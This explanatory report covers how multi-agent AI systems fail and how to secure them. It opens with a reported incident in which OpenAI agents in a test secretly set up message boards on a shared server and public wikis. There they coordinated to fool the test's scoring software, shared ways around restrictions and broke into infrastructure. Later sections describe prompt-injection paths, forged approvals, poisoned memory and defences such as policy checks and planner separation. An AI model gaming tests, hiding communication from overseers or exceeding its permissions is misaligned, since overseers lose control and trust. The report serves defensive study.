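The agents' main goal was to find a general way to fool the test's scoring software, and they hadn't done so by 13 July. METR thinks the agents reached several intermediate goals that a single agent probably couldn't have, partly because some risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR also says some of the coordination may have been a distraction, and it has no measure of the overall benefit.

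Sharing also spread a mistake. Within hours, the agents had worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring software would check how they had found them. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways around this nonexistent check, and they used the board to coordinate.

The investigation also covered only 26 June to 13 July and did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators say their report mentions every important redaction. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The same model ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR found errors in this analysis and warns that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The message counts are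 therefore more reliable than the account of who directed whom.

### Earlier boards and public wikis

The July message board wasn't the first. OpenAI says that agents in training began leaving notes on the same kind of server in May, using a shared login that the company had given them for downloading packages. This didn't require exploiting a vulnerability. In late June, security staff traced an alert to a test in which agents were using the server as a message board, but decided that the test could continue.

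After heavy agent traffic made the server unavailable on 4 July, OpenAI replaced it, removed the shared login from new work and blocked some routes. The replacement erased the old messages. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day agents had started two new boards by different means.

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published in September 2026, describes other agents that posted on public websites, although they were supposed to read the internet without writing to it. It reports about 18,000 posts, most of them on a little-used German wiki. The agents were doing timed web-research tasks. Many got questions that others had already answered, and some later questions allowed only about a minute. The agents began by posting useful links on 24 May. In the week from 16 June, they made about 13,000 edits, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions.

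The investigators behind collusion.wiki could see the agents' posts but not their reasoning. They believe these agents were a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that agents had used wikis as message boards. A few days later, Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) quoted a Reuters report that agents had used more than ten other websites.

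Developments since October mostly concern responsibility and disclosure. California filed a complaint against OpenAI on 17 November that cites the July attack, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. OpenAI has published a framework for investigating and disclosing its models' misbehaviour, according to Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a summary of a Science Focus article.

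### A repairable fault or a tendency

One explanation is that OpenAI failed to isolate the agents, a problem ordinary engineering can fix. The agents shared a server that didn't separate its users, and many had tasks with no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. If each agent had had its own login and copy of the packages, and every task had been solvable, the agents would have had nowhere to put the board and little use for it.

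The test also lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its product software and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This is encouraging, but the experiments measured break-ins, so they don't show whether agents would stop using unauthorised channels.

The alternative explanation is that capable agents tend to start communicating whenever they share a place to write and face a common obstacle. OpenAI's agents did so on different systems, and did so again within two days of losing an earlier board. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the wiki posts show this can also happen on harmless tasks.

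OpenAI traces agents' unauthorised communication to their training. The company teaches models to work together through an official tool, and some apparently learned to improvise other channels when the tool was unavailable. Training then rewarded this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

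Most of these cases involve one company's models, so they aren't independent evidence of a general tendency. The agents that started the July board had also trained during the period when an earlier board was available, so they may have learned a habit that different training would prevent. However, METR mentions reports of improvised boards among other companies' agents. Anthropic's agents also took on specialised roles without instructions, but Anthropic had given them a forum.

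Both explanations support better isolation, but the isolation would have to be more reliable if agents have a tendency to start boards. Suppose safeguards cut each agent's chance of starting a board from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If agents act independently, the chance that at least one of them starts a board is then 0.04% in a team of four, but still 86% in a test with 20,000 agents. A single founder is enough, because the other agents only have to find the board.

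### Evidence that would separate the explanations

To find out whether agents keep to their given channels after OpenAI's repairs, researchers need to count attempts to make new boards. Good isolation would prevent a board whether or not the agents tried to make one.

Researchers could test whether agents keep to the channels they are given by providing a harmless shared store in some runs and separate stores in others, with both solvable and impossible tasks. They could also vary whether the agents have an official channel, whether their instructions ban other communication, and whether their training included collaboration tools. The experiment should include models from several companies.

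| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Attempts almost disappear when the tasks are solvable and product safeguards are on | The unusual test conditions caused most of the problem |
| Only models trained with collaboration tools try to communicate | The models learned a habit that different training could prevent |
| Models from several companies try, even when their instructions forbid it | Capable agents have a general tendency to seek channels |
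| Agents look for a new channel after losing one | Closing channels one at a time won't be enough |

The most useful figure would be the share of agents that try to contact others when they have the opportunity. METR's analysis can't provide it because it covers only agents that took part in the board. Measuring it would also require large tests, because even if none of 300 agents tried, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 200 agents in a run of 20,000.

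## How a message becomes an action in each structure

The messages on OpenAI's improvised board did Hugging Face no harm by themselves. The harm came when agents acted on them. In general, a text can cause an effect if a path leads from its author to an acting agent and nothing refuses it, either along the path or at the tool:

author → agent 1 → ... → agent k → tool → effect

The author can be anyone whose words enter an agent's context, including a stranger who sends an email. Each arrow between agents can be a message, a blackboard entry or a shared file that isn't on the diagram. Agent k can be any agent with a suitable tool or credential, even a credential it found in a message. A refusal can come from an agent, a person or a policy check, which is a rule ordinary software applies to allow or refuse a tool call.

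A designer can look for open paths without predicting how a model will respond to every possible email. An open path doesn't guarantee the effect, though, since an agent along the way may ignore the text.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

The standard account of how such a path does damage is older than language models. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

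1. Tymshare let its compiler, a program that translates code, write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics there.
2. The same directory held the company's billing file.
3. A user ran the compiler and gave the billing file's name as the place to put some optional debugging output.
4. The operating system saw that the compiler could write in that directory and let it overwrite the billing file.

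The user had no authority to write to the billing file. The compiler did, but Tymshare had granted it that authority for writing statistics. The compiler also had authority from the user to write the debugging output, and it had no way to indicate which of the two authorities it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy, which is a component led to misuse its authority by a party that lacks that authority.

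Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare added the extra permission. Similarly, a Reader that handles suppliers' emails well could become dangerous as soon as the company gives it the payment tool, even if its model and instructions stay the same. Hardy also explains that the compiler couldn't rely on checking for suspicious file names, because new sensitive files appear and some requests to write in that directory are legitimate, just as some suppliers do change banks.

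*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes what changes when the deputy is an agent. The agent's decisions depend on its prompt and vary from run to run, the authority it uses may come from several people and systems, and the harmful request arrives as ordinary content, such as a sentence in a document. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that when one agent delegates to another, the failure depends on the receiving agent treating the request as authorized.

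The usual way to limit the damage is least privilege, a principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and user should have only the privileges that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder, in a passage quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005), reason that this reduces the damage from an accident or error and the number of privileged programs that interact with one another. For a team of agents, this means giving the payment tool to as few of them as possible.

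### One email in four structures

Suppose the company owes a supplier $1,900. The finance manager has authorised payments of up to $5,000, and the company's software gives that authority to any agent with the payment tool. A thief then sends an email claiming that the supplier's account now ends in 47. The same four agents could handle it in four ways:

| Structure | Acting agents | Shortest path | Checks on that path | Whose authority the payment uses |
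|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers who all hold the payment tool | 4 | Email → Reader → payment | None | The manager's, through a credential that all four share |
| Chain | 1 | Email → Reader → Planner → Reviewer → Payer → payment | The Reviewer | The manager's, through the Payer's credential, after the Reviewer approves |
| Coordinator that passes on orders | 1 | Email → Reader → Planner → Payer → payment | None | The manager's, through the Payer's credential, on the Planner's order |
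| Blackboard that the Payer reads | 1 | Email → Reader → board → Payer → payment | None | The manager's, through the Payer's credential, with no order from anyone |

The table counts only separate checks. Any agent on a path might also notice the fraud, but that isn't its job.

**Peers.** The Reader can pay the thief without sending a message or waiting for a debate in which the others might object. Each additional agent that can act also adds a chance for a mistake. If each of four agents has a 5% chance of paying the thief after reading the email, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one pays is 1 − 0.95^4 = 18.5%. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

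When several agents can make payments, they can also overspend together even if no one is trying to steal. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated office work by agents, let five customer-service agents pay compensation to the same customer. Their total exceeded a shared cap in 47 of 60 runs, and this could happen even when each payment was within the agent's own limit. Likewise, four peers with a limit of $5,000 each could spend $20,000 unless software keeps a joint total.

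In the **chain**, the only path to the Payer goes through the Reviewer, so this is the safest of the four layouts for this email. The protection still depends on the Planner passing on the warning that nobody has confirmed the account. The Payer also has to verify that an approval came from the Reviewer, because approvals are text and can be forged.

**Coordinator.** The Planner directs the other three agents. It can consult the Reviewer but doesn't have to. Only the Payer holds the payment tool, but it follows the Planner's orders, so the Planner can cause a payment.

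**Blackboard.** The Reader posts the new account number and the Payer can read it immediately. The Reviewer may be about to post an objection, but the Payer doesn't know that. Suppose the Reviewer catches 90% of fraudulent changes. In the chain, 10% get through, if the other agents notice nothing. If the Payer acts before the Reviewer posts in 20% of runs on the board, the share that gets through is

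0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 28%

A more accurate Reviewer could not bring this below 20%. To get below that, the company would have to keep the Payer from acting until the Reviewer has posted a decision.

### Topology and authority are separate choices

Since moving the payment tool changes no links, a flat or hierarchical layout of the same four agents can have one acting agent or four:

| Layout | Who can pay | Links | Acting agents | Shortest path |
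|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | The Payer | 12 | 1 | Email → Reader → Payer → payment |
| Flat | Everyone | 12 | 4 | Email → Reader → payment |
| Hierarchical | The Payer | 6 | 1 | Email → Reader → coordinator → Payer → payment |
| Hierarchical | Everyone, because subagents inherit the coordinator's credentials | 6 | 4 | Email → Reader → payment |

The flat group with one Payer has twice as many links as the hierarchy with inherited credentials, but it is harder for the thief to exploit because the email has to influence the Payer. A single policy check on the Payer's tool would cover every path. In the hierarchy, misleading any of the four agents is enough. Someone who looked only at the diagrams would probably think the hierarchy was more tightly controlled.

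For this reason, Surapani and colleagues recommend drawing two graphs, one showing who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and another showing where information came from and where it can go. A tool can appear in both. For example, an agent needs permission to open an email inbox, which is also a source of text written by strangers. Whoever decides whether to allow a tool call needs both graphs to check what authority is available and whether the text that led to the call should be allowed to invoke that authority.

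Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, simulated how inherited credentials affect what a compromised subagent can do. In each of 2,000 random scenarios, a subagent that had inherited a broad credential could perform all 8,100 actions possible in the artificial environment. With credentials limited to its task, it could perform 1.5 on average. Both results follow directly from how the simulation assigns permissions, so they illustrate the size of the gap in principle. Real tasks may need broader permissions than the simulated ones.

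### How a read-only limit disappears

A limit at the start of a task may not survive until the tool call. Surapani and colleagues trace an example:

1. A user authorises a coordinator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The coordinator opens a message that contains a stranger's text.
3. The text requests an action, such as making a payment.
4. The coordinator passes the request to a finance subagent, without mentioning that the task is read-only.
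5. The subagent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through.
6. The payment service knows which agent called it, but can't tell that a stranger's text prompted the call or that the user allowed only reading.

Every login in this example is genuine. The limit existed only in the user's request for a summary, and the coordinator left it out of the brief. One way to preserve it is to allow an action only if everyone in the chain had permission for it:

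allowed actions = user's grant ∩ coordinator's permissions ∩ subagent's permissions

The user granted {read}, the coordinator has {read, pay} and the subagent has {pay}. No action appears in all three sets, so software that checked the whole chain would refuse the payment. The payment service in the example checks only the subagent's set, so it would allow the payment.

Current permission formats make the full check difficult. A permission such as "files.read" gives access to files but doesn't record which documents the task needs, who may receive the contents or when the task ends. The end time matters because authority can outlast the task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes subagents that keep running after someone shuts down their supervisor, and warns that withdrawing a permission mid-task has to interrupt agents already working.

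Ma and colleagues measured how often access limits are lost when one agent delegates to another. In their simulation, a person asks an agent for information, and that agent asks a specialist with access to restricted records. The specialist can check what the person may see. Across ten models, restricted information reached someone without permission in 70 of 90 runs, and the specialist never asked about the person's permissions in any run. The first agent forwarded 70 of the 73 disclosures it received.

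Leaks varied by model, from one in nine runs to all nine. They also varied by the kind of information. Performance ratings appeared in 21 of 30 answers and salary details in none, which suggests that models recognise some information as sensitive without being told. After a repair that passed the requester's permissions along with the request, 20 new runs with one model produced no leaks. Nobody attacked the system in any of these runs, so agents can bypass the limit just by trying to help.

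### What studies found in existing frameworks

Most builders start from a framework, a software kit that supplies the agent loop and routes messages and tool calls. Three studies from 2026 examined what popular frameworks check before a tool runs: *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic), a study by Dantuluri and Sundi, and *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues).

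| Study | Examined | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellafe Zuvic | LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex, Stripe Agent Toolkit | Read the public code and ran an unauthorised call in LangChain and LlamaIndex | None checks the values in each call by default |
| Dantuluri and Sundi | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Model Context Protocol | Ran LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the protocol's specification | The three frameworks' defaults stop none of four threats, and the protocol partly stops one |
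| Lazer and colleagues | LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen, OpenClaw | Ran 12 experiments with GPT-4o mini | Unchecked handoffs and forged approvals succeeded in all four |

Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes limiting which tools an agent has from deciding whether a particular call is allowed, given its values. All the audited frameworks can do the first, but none does the second by default. A payment tool might require an account number and an amount, and a call with an attacker's account number would meet that requirement. In the demonstration, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account in a mock system. The call was fixed in advance, so the demonstration tests the software but doesn't show how often a model would write such a call. In a companion test of 27 models, cheaper models attempted unauthorised calls in 60% of trials on average, and flagship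 models in 19%.

The four threats in Dantuluri and Sundi's analysis are a confused deputy, reuse of a stolen credential, text that leads an agent to exceed its permissions, and a compromised subagent. The Model Context Protocol limits where someone can reuse a stolen credential, but it doesn't narrow permissions at each handover between agents or record the chain of delegation. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells software for this problem, and they based two of their four assessments on reading code and one on reading a specification. Still, their findings agree with Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit, which covers some of the same software.

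Lazer and colleagues come closest to testing the path condition with a real model. In one experiment, an agent read a project summary containing a planted request and passed the request to a second agent that could open protected files. In all four frameworks tested, the second agent opened a protected file and disclosed the secret in it. In another experiment, an outsider's message falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved an action, and the agent with the tool carried it out, again in all four frameworks. A Payer that accepts the words "the Reviewer approved this" has the same weakness.

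Restricting the first agent on a path didn't stop a message from causing an action if that agent's output passed freely to a more powerful one. Lazer and colleagues gave encoded text to an agent that could decode it but couldn't create files. Software passed the decoded text to a second agent, which created the file that the text requested. This happened in three of the four frameworks. In the fourth, the second agent created a file with the wrong name because of a decoding error.

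These failures occurred in versions that Lazer and colleagues deliberately built without authorisation checks. Adding checks stopped both the planted handoff and the forged approval. The experiments, which used one older, small model, therefore show what the frameworks permit but not how often companies' systems fail. The frameworks' defenders can fairly say that the software isn't presented as managing authority and that this job is left to the developer. But if a developer forgets the checks, the system will still work normally on every legitimate invoice, so nothing will reveal that they are missing.

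### Links that the result depends on

Results depend on some links between agents much more than others, which a diagram of the links does not show. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the messages on one link at a time with plausible false information and counting how often a normally correct result became wrong. In a simulated customer-service team, the most damaging 20% of links accounted for 59% of the successful attacks.

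Each customer-service agent saw only the records for its own role. On average, corrupting a link changed the result about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in an all-to-all group, where agents had other sources to compare. In debates, where every agent had the whole question, the average was about 7% even in the most vulnerable layout.

MESA is also the name of the method for predicting which links matter before an attack happens. It gives each link eight ranks between 0 and 1, with higher ranks for greater risk, and averages them:

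score = (r1 + r2 + ... + r8) / 8

Six ranks come from the graph, such as how many shortest routes use the link and whether another route exists. The other two come from running ordinary tasks, first with the link removed and then with its messages replaced by empty filler, and measuring how much accuracy drops. The two kinds of evidence can produce different rankings. In the payment chain, four of the six sender-receiver routes use the link from Planner to Reviewer, and only three use the link from Reviewer to Payer. Ranking by the graph alone would place the first link higher, even though a false message on the second would bypass the Reviewer.

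The table shows the share of successful attacks that entered through the links each method picked:

| Links picked | At random | By the graph alone | By MESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 15.5% | 16.9% | 33.9% |
| Top 20% | 22.0% | 24.9% | 42.9% |

Using the graph alone to find the critical links worked barely better than chance. Most of the improvement came from running the system, so a designer can't find these links just by studying the diagram.

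Li and colleagues found that detectors for false messages prevented 32.2% of attacks when placed on the top 20% of links, 14.0% when placed at random, and 34.0% when placed on every link. But an attacker who knew which links had detectors could use other links and succeed up to 97% of the time. The ranking and detector tests used three small open-weight models, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones.

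Real attackers usually can't reach every link. An outsider could more easily influence messages from the agent that talked to customers than messages between internal agents, but the customer-facing agent's messages did less damage. Reports from the database agent did more damage than customers' claims because other agents treated the reports as facts. A thief's claim could gain credibility the same way if the Reader repeats it as its own finding.

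MESA scores only the links that agents use during ordinary runs. In the flat group with one Payer, the Reader may never write to the Payer while the invoices are genuine. MESA would then not score that link, even though it is on the shortest path from a thief's email to a payment.

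## Whether an agent's judgement can be the last check before an action

A path from a stranger's email to an agent that can act does no harm if a reliable check at the end refuses the wrong tool calls. That check could be another agent that judges whether the request makes sense, or it could be a policy check. A system can have both, but its builder still has to choose which one decides when they disagree.

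### The case for a capable reviewer

Rules work only for cases that somebody thought of in advance. A rule can confirm that a file is going to an approved address, but not that it's the file the recipient asked for. A reviewing agent can read the request, the file and the earlier correspondence, and notice that the attachment is last year's report, even if nobody wrote a rule for that mistake.

Strict rules also block legitimate work. In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) compared their rule-based system with Progent, in which a model writes rules for each task. GPT-4o completed 78% of ordinary tasks under AgentCap and 68% under Progent, whose rules often rejected legitimate values that they didn't cover.

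Newer models are also much harder to mislead. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each, in teams with a coordinator and no defence outside the models. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. On that test, an outside check would have made GPT-5.5 complete fewer tasks without preventing any attacks. Reviewers may also improve with each new model, whereas somebody has to rewrite a rule to improve it.

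### The case for a check outside the models

Dantuluri and Sundi consider a system well governed only if an agent can't exceed the authority it was given, even when an attacker completely controls its output. If an agent's judgement controls access, anyone who misleads the agent gains that access.

A reviewer has to read a text to judge it, and that text may contain an attack. A policy check can work from the proposed action, the resource it affects and the company's own records. The attacker's text isn't part of that input, so it can't change how the check evaluates a given action.

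A low attack success rate is also weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a large set of trials in which all 13 frontier models sometimes followed injected instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. At 0.5%, an attacker has a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, and over 99% in 1,000. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score on their benchmark may not mean it is immune to stronger attacks.

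Both arguments can be right, because somebody can deceive a reviewer, and a rule fails in cases its author didn't foresee. An experiment with both a reviewer and a policy check can show how each behaves under attack.

### A compromised reviewer and a forged approval

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, built a system of four agents, although only the Researcher and the Validator run a language model. Each task goes through the same steps:

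1. The Supervisor, which is ordinary software, starts the task.
2. The Researcher retrieves a document and summarises it.
3. The Validator reviews the summary and approves or blocks the action.
4. The Executor carries out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email headers, kept in an isolated test environment.

Safin and colleagues wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, covering 13 types of action. They ran each task with three random seeds, for 180 trials per condition in the main comparison. In some conditions, the Executor also made two outside checks. It required a signed token, valid for one task and one use, and it consulted a policy check that independently determined whether the action was allowed.

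The first attack poisoned the agents' shared memory. In practice, a routine replaced the Validator, approved everything and signed its approvals with the system's own key. In the second attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a claim that the task had already been approved, a confidence score and an invented source. The Validator then read the Researcher's summary without being told where it came from.

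| Attack | Outside checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked | Unsafe tasks where the review was bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | Off | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Poisoned memory | On | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged approval | Off | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Forged approval | On | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |
| Forged approval, with a filter | On | 0% | 7.4% | 4.2% |

When the memory was poisoned, the outside checks stopped every unsafe action even though the reviewer remained fully compromised. This result meets Dantuluri and Sundi's standard.

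The forged approval gives some support to the other view. The Validator flagged the claim as suspicious and blocked every unsafe task, with or without outside checks, but the claim also led it to block about half of the safe ones. That share fell from 59.3% to 49.1% with the outside checks. The fall reflects variation in the Validator's own judgement, because the checks can only stop actions it has approved.

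To reduce the false alarms, Safin and colleagues added an Observer, another call to the same model that removes claims of prior approval before the Validator reads the summary. The share of safe tasks blocked fell to 7.4% (8 of 108 trials). Without those claims as an obvious warning sign, the Validator approved 3 of 72 unsafe tasks, and the outside checks stopped all three.

The experiment is small, and its design limits what the main figures show. The bypass rate had to be 100%, because the routine that replaced the Validator never reviewed anything. The policy check in the main runs used the same labels that Safin and colleagues used to grade the results, so its perfect score shows that the software enforced a correct policy, not that anyone could have written one. They then tested a separate policy, a hand-written list of permitted actions and resources. It also stopped every unsafe action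 and matched the labels on all 60 tasks, but they wrote both the list and the tasks.

All the runs used one 31-billion-parameter model, Gemma 4. The forged approval was conspicuous, and a subtler one might succeed more often. Even if the Validator had faced 24 independent unsafe tasks and blocked them all, its true failure rate could be as high as about 12%.

### What a signature proves

Safin and colleagues also tested the two outside checks separately, using one seed. Against the poisoned memory, the signed token alone was no better than having no checks. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe action.

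The token carries a code that software computes from the approval and a secret key, so the code no longer matches if anyone changes the approval. A valid code shows that someone with the key approved this action for this task, but, as Safin and colleagues point out, it can't show that the action is permitted. In this attack the compromised reviewer had the key, so its approvals carried valid codes even though they were wrong.

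Signatures still prevent an attacker who doesn't have the key from forging an approval, moving a real one to another task or using it twice, though Safin and colleagues didn't test this. A builder can also keep the key away from the agents. Dantuluri and Sundi's software issues all the tokens itself and ties each one to a particular agent. It rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in their test. However, a stolen token did work for an attacker who could also impersonate the agent it belonged to.

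### Permissions that can only shrink

An outside check needs to know what each agent may do, including agents that received their task from another agent. Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain, describes a set of permissions as

S = (R, A, D, X)

where R is the resources an agent may use, A the types of action, D the classes of data and X the combinations of actions that it must not perform in one session. When one agent delegates to another, software combines the first agent's permissions with those of the second agent's role:

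S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

As with the read-only invoice task, only what appears in both sets survives, but here the receiving agent also inherits every ban from either.

Suppose a coordinator may read, edit and email files in the contracts and invoices folders. It delegates to a subagent whose role allows reading and emailing files in the invoices and payroll folders. The role also bans reading a file and emailing outsiders in the same session. The subagent can then read and email files only in the invoices folder, and the ban applies.

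Spending limits work the same way. If a coordinator has used part of its budget, the subagent starts with that part already spent. The resources a compromised agent can reach therefore never increase from one delegation to the next, though they can stay the same if nobody narrows the permissions.

An agent may need to read confidential files for one task and email outsiders for another, but doing both could leak a file. Separate permissions can't prevent this, so the system bans certain combinations of actions. Software records what the session has already done and refuses any action that would complete a banned pair. An attacker could get around this by copying the file first and sending it to a colleague's account, so the system also supports bans on longer sequences.

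Muruaga simulated a completely misled model by inserting the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one. The results come from two public collections of attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent:

| Attack | Success without the checks | Success with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out (AgentDojo) | 75–100% | 0% |
| Deleting things (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Altering things, such as calendar entries (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |
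| Stealing data (InjecAgent) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm through one action (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% |

The checks took less than a quarter of a millisecond in 99% of cases, but they blocked legitimate work. Across 949 AgentDojo runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points. The drop was 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the refused actions.

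AgentCap gives an agent permission for one action at a time:

1. The agent proposes a tool call and declares its purpose.
2. Software checks the call against a policy. It looks at whether the purpose is allowed, whether the agent has completed any required earlier steps, and whether sensitive values come from a trusted source.
3. If every check passes, the software issues a signed token for that action.
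4. A gateway in front of the tool checks the token and then makes the call.

In Suresh and Gao's banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must have permission to check the balance first, and the recipient must appear in a trusted source such as the user's instructions. An account number found only in a stranger's email therefore fails, even if the agent finds the email sensible.

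An agent can pass a token to a subagent under these conditions, where the subagent's values carry a prime:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The action a and resource r stay the same. The number of permitted calls b and the expiry time e can't increase. The number of further delegations d has to fall with each delegation, so the chain must end.

| Test and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Drop in ordinary tasks completed |
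|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from one run, so small differences mean little. Each benchmark also involves only one agent. There is less evidence on delegation, and it comes from constructed cases. Muruaga's software gave the expected result in 99 scenarios with two to eight delegations, and AgentCap blocked nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

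AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal. The score starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value each time, so three refusals in a row reduce it to 0.27, and the software then revokes all the agent's permissions. This limits an attacker probing for gaps. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, points out that agents are designed to look for another route when a request is denied, so an honest agent could lose all its permissions after trying three wrong routes.

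### Separating the agent that reads from the one that plans

A different approach keeps untrusted text away from any model that chooses actions. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the best-known version, CaMeL, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores each tool's result without showing it to the planner.
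3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads any untrusted text and returns values such as a name or a summary.
4. The software labels each value with its origin and applies security policies to these labels before each tool call.

Text in an email can't add a step to the program, because the planner wrote it before anyone opened the email.

This guarantee covers one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when agents give one another instructions. They used three agents, all running CaMeL, and asked one of them, the coordinator, to send a co-worker a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted request to email them to an outsider. The request did not reach the database agent's planner or the coordinator's. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, whose planner treated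 the whole instruction as trusted and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' data to the outsider.

Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving planner gets the instruction and the variables' names, but not their values. Software rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool's output, so the coordinator can't paste in the summary, even by mistake.

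Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. On a separate test of industrial maintenance tasks, ordinary CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for the two strongest. Most of the drop therefore comes from planning without seeing any results, and this affects stronger models less.

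Planning without seeing the screen in advance is hardest when an agent works by looking at one. In Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues' *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner has to write a program that covers every screen the agent might encounter. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

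Separation also leaves the attacker some influence. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an injection can't add a tool call but can change the answers that the plan uses. Foerster and colleagues call one form of this "branch steering". Their planner included a step to close any cookie notices. When an advertisement looked like a cookie notice, the agent followed the plan and clicked it, which took the agent to an attacker's site.

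A thief can also steal a supplier's payment without an extra tool call. If the plan is "find the supplier's account number in the email and pay it", the thief only has to change the number. Preventing this requires a policy on where the number may come from, like the one in AgentCap. Peters-Gill et al. and Foerster et al. both turned such policies off in their experiments, so their results measure only the protection from separating the planner.

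The origin labels can also miss an influence when a program skips a branch, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes in CaMeL. Suppose a program sets "approved" to "yes" and changes it to "no" if an email mentions a dispute. If the email doesn't mention one, "approved" stays "yes", and its label doesn't show that the email determined the value.

### Asking a person to confirm the effect

When neither rules nor agents can settle whether to allow an action, software can pause and ask a person. How much this helps depends on what the person sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool,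 recipient and file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows the problem.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. Each person used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
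| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

According to the statement of effect, the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The statement didn't cover whether this would break the user's instruction.

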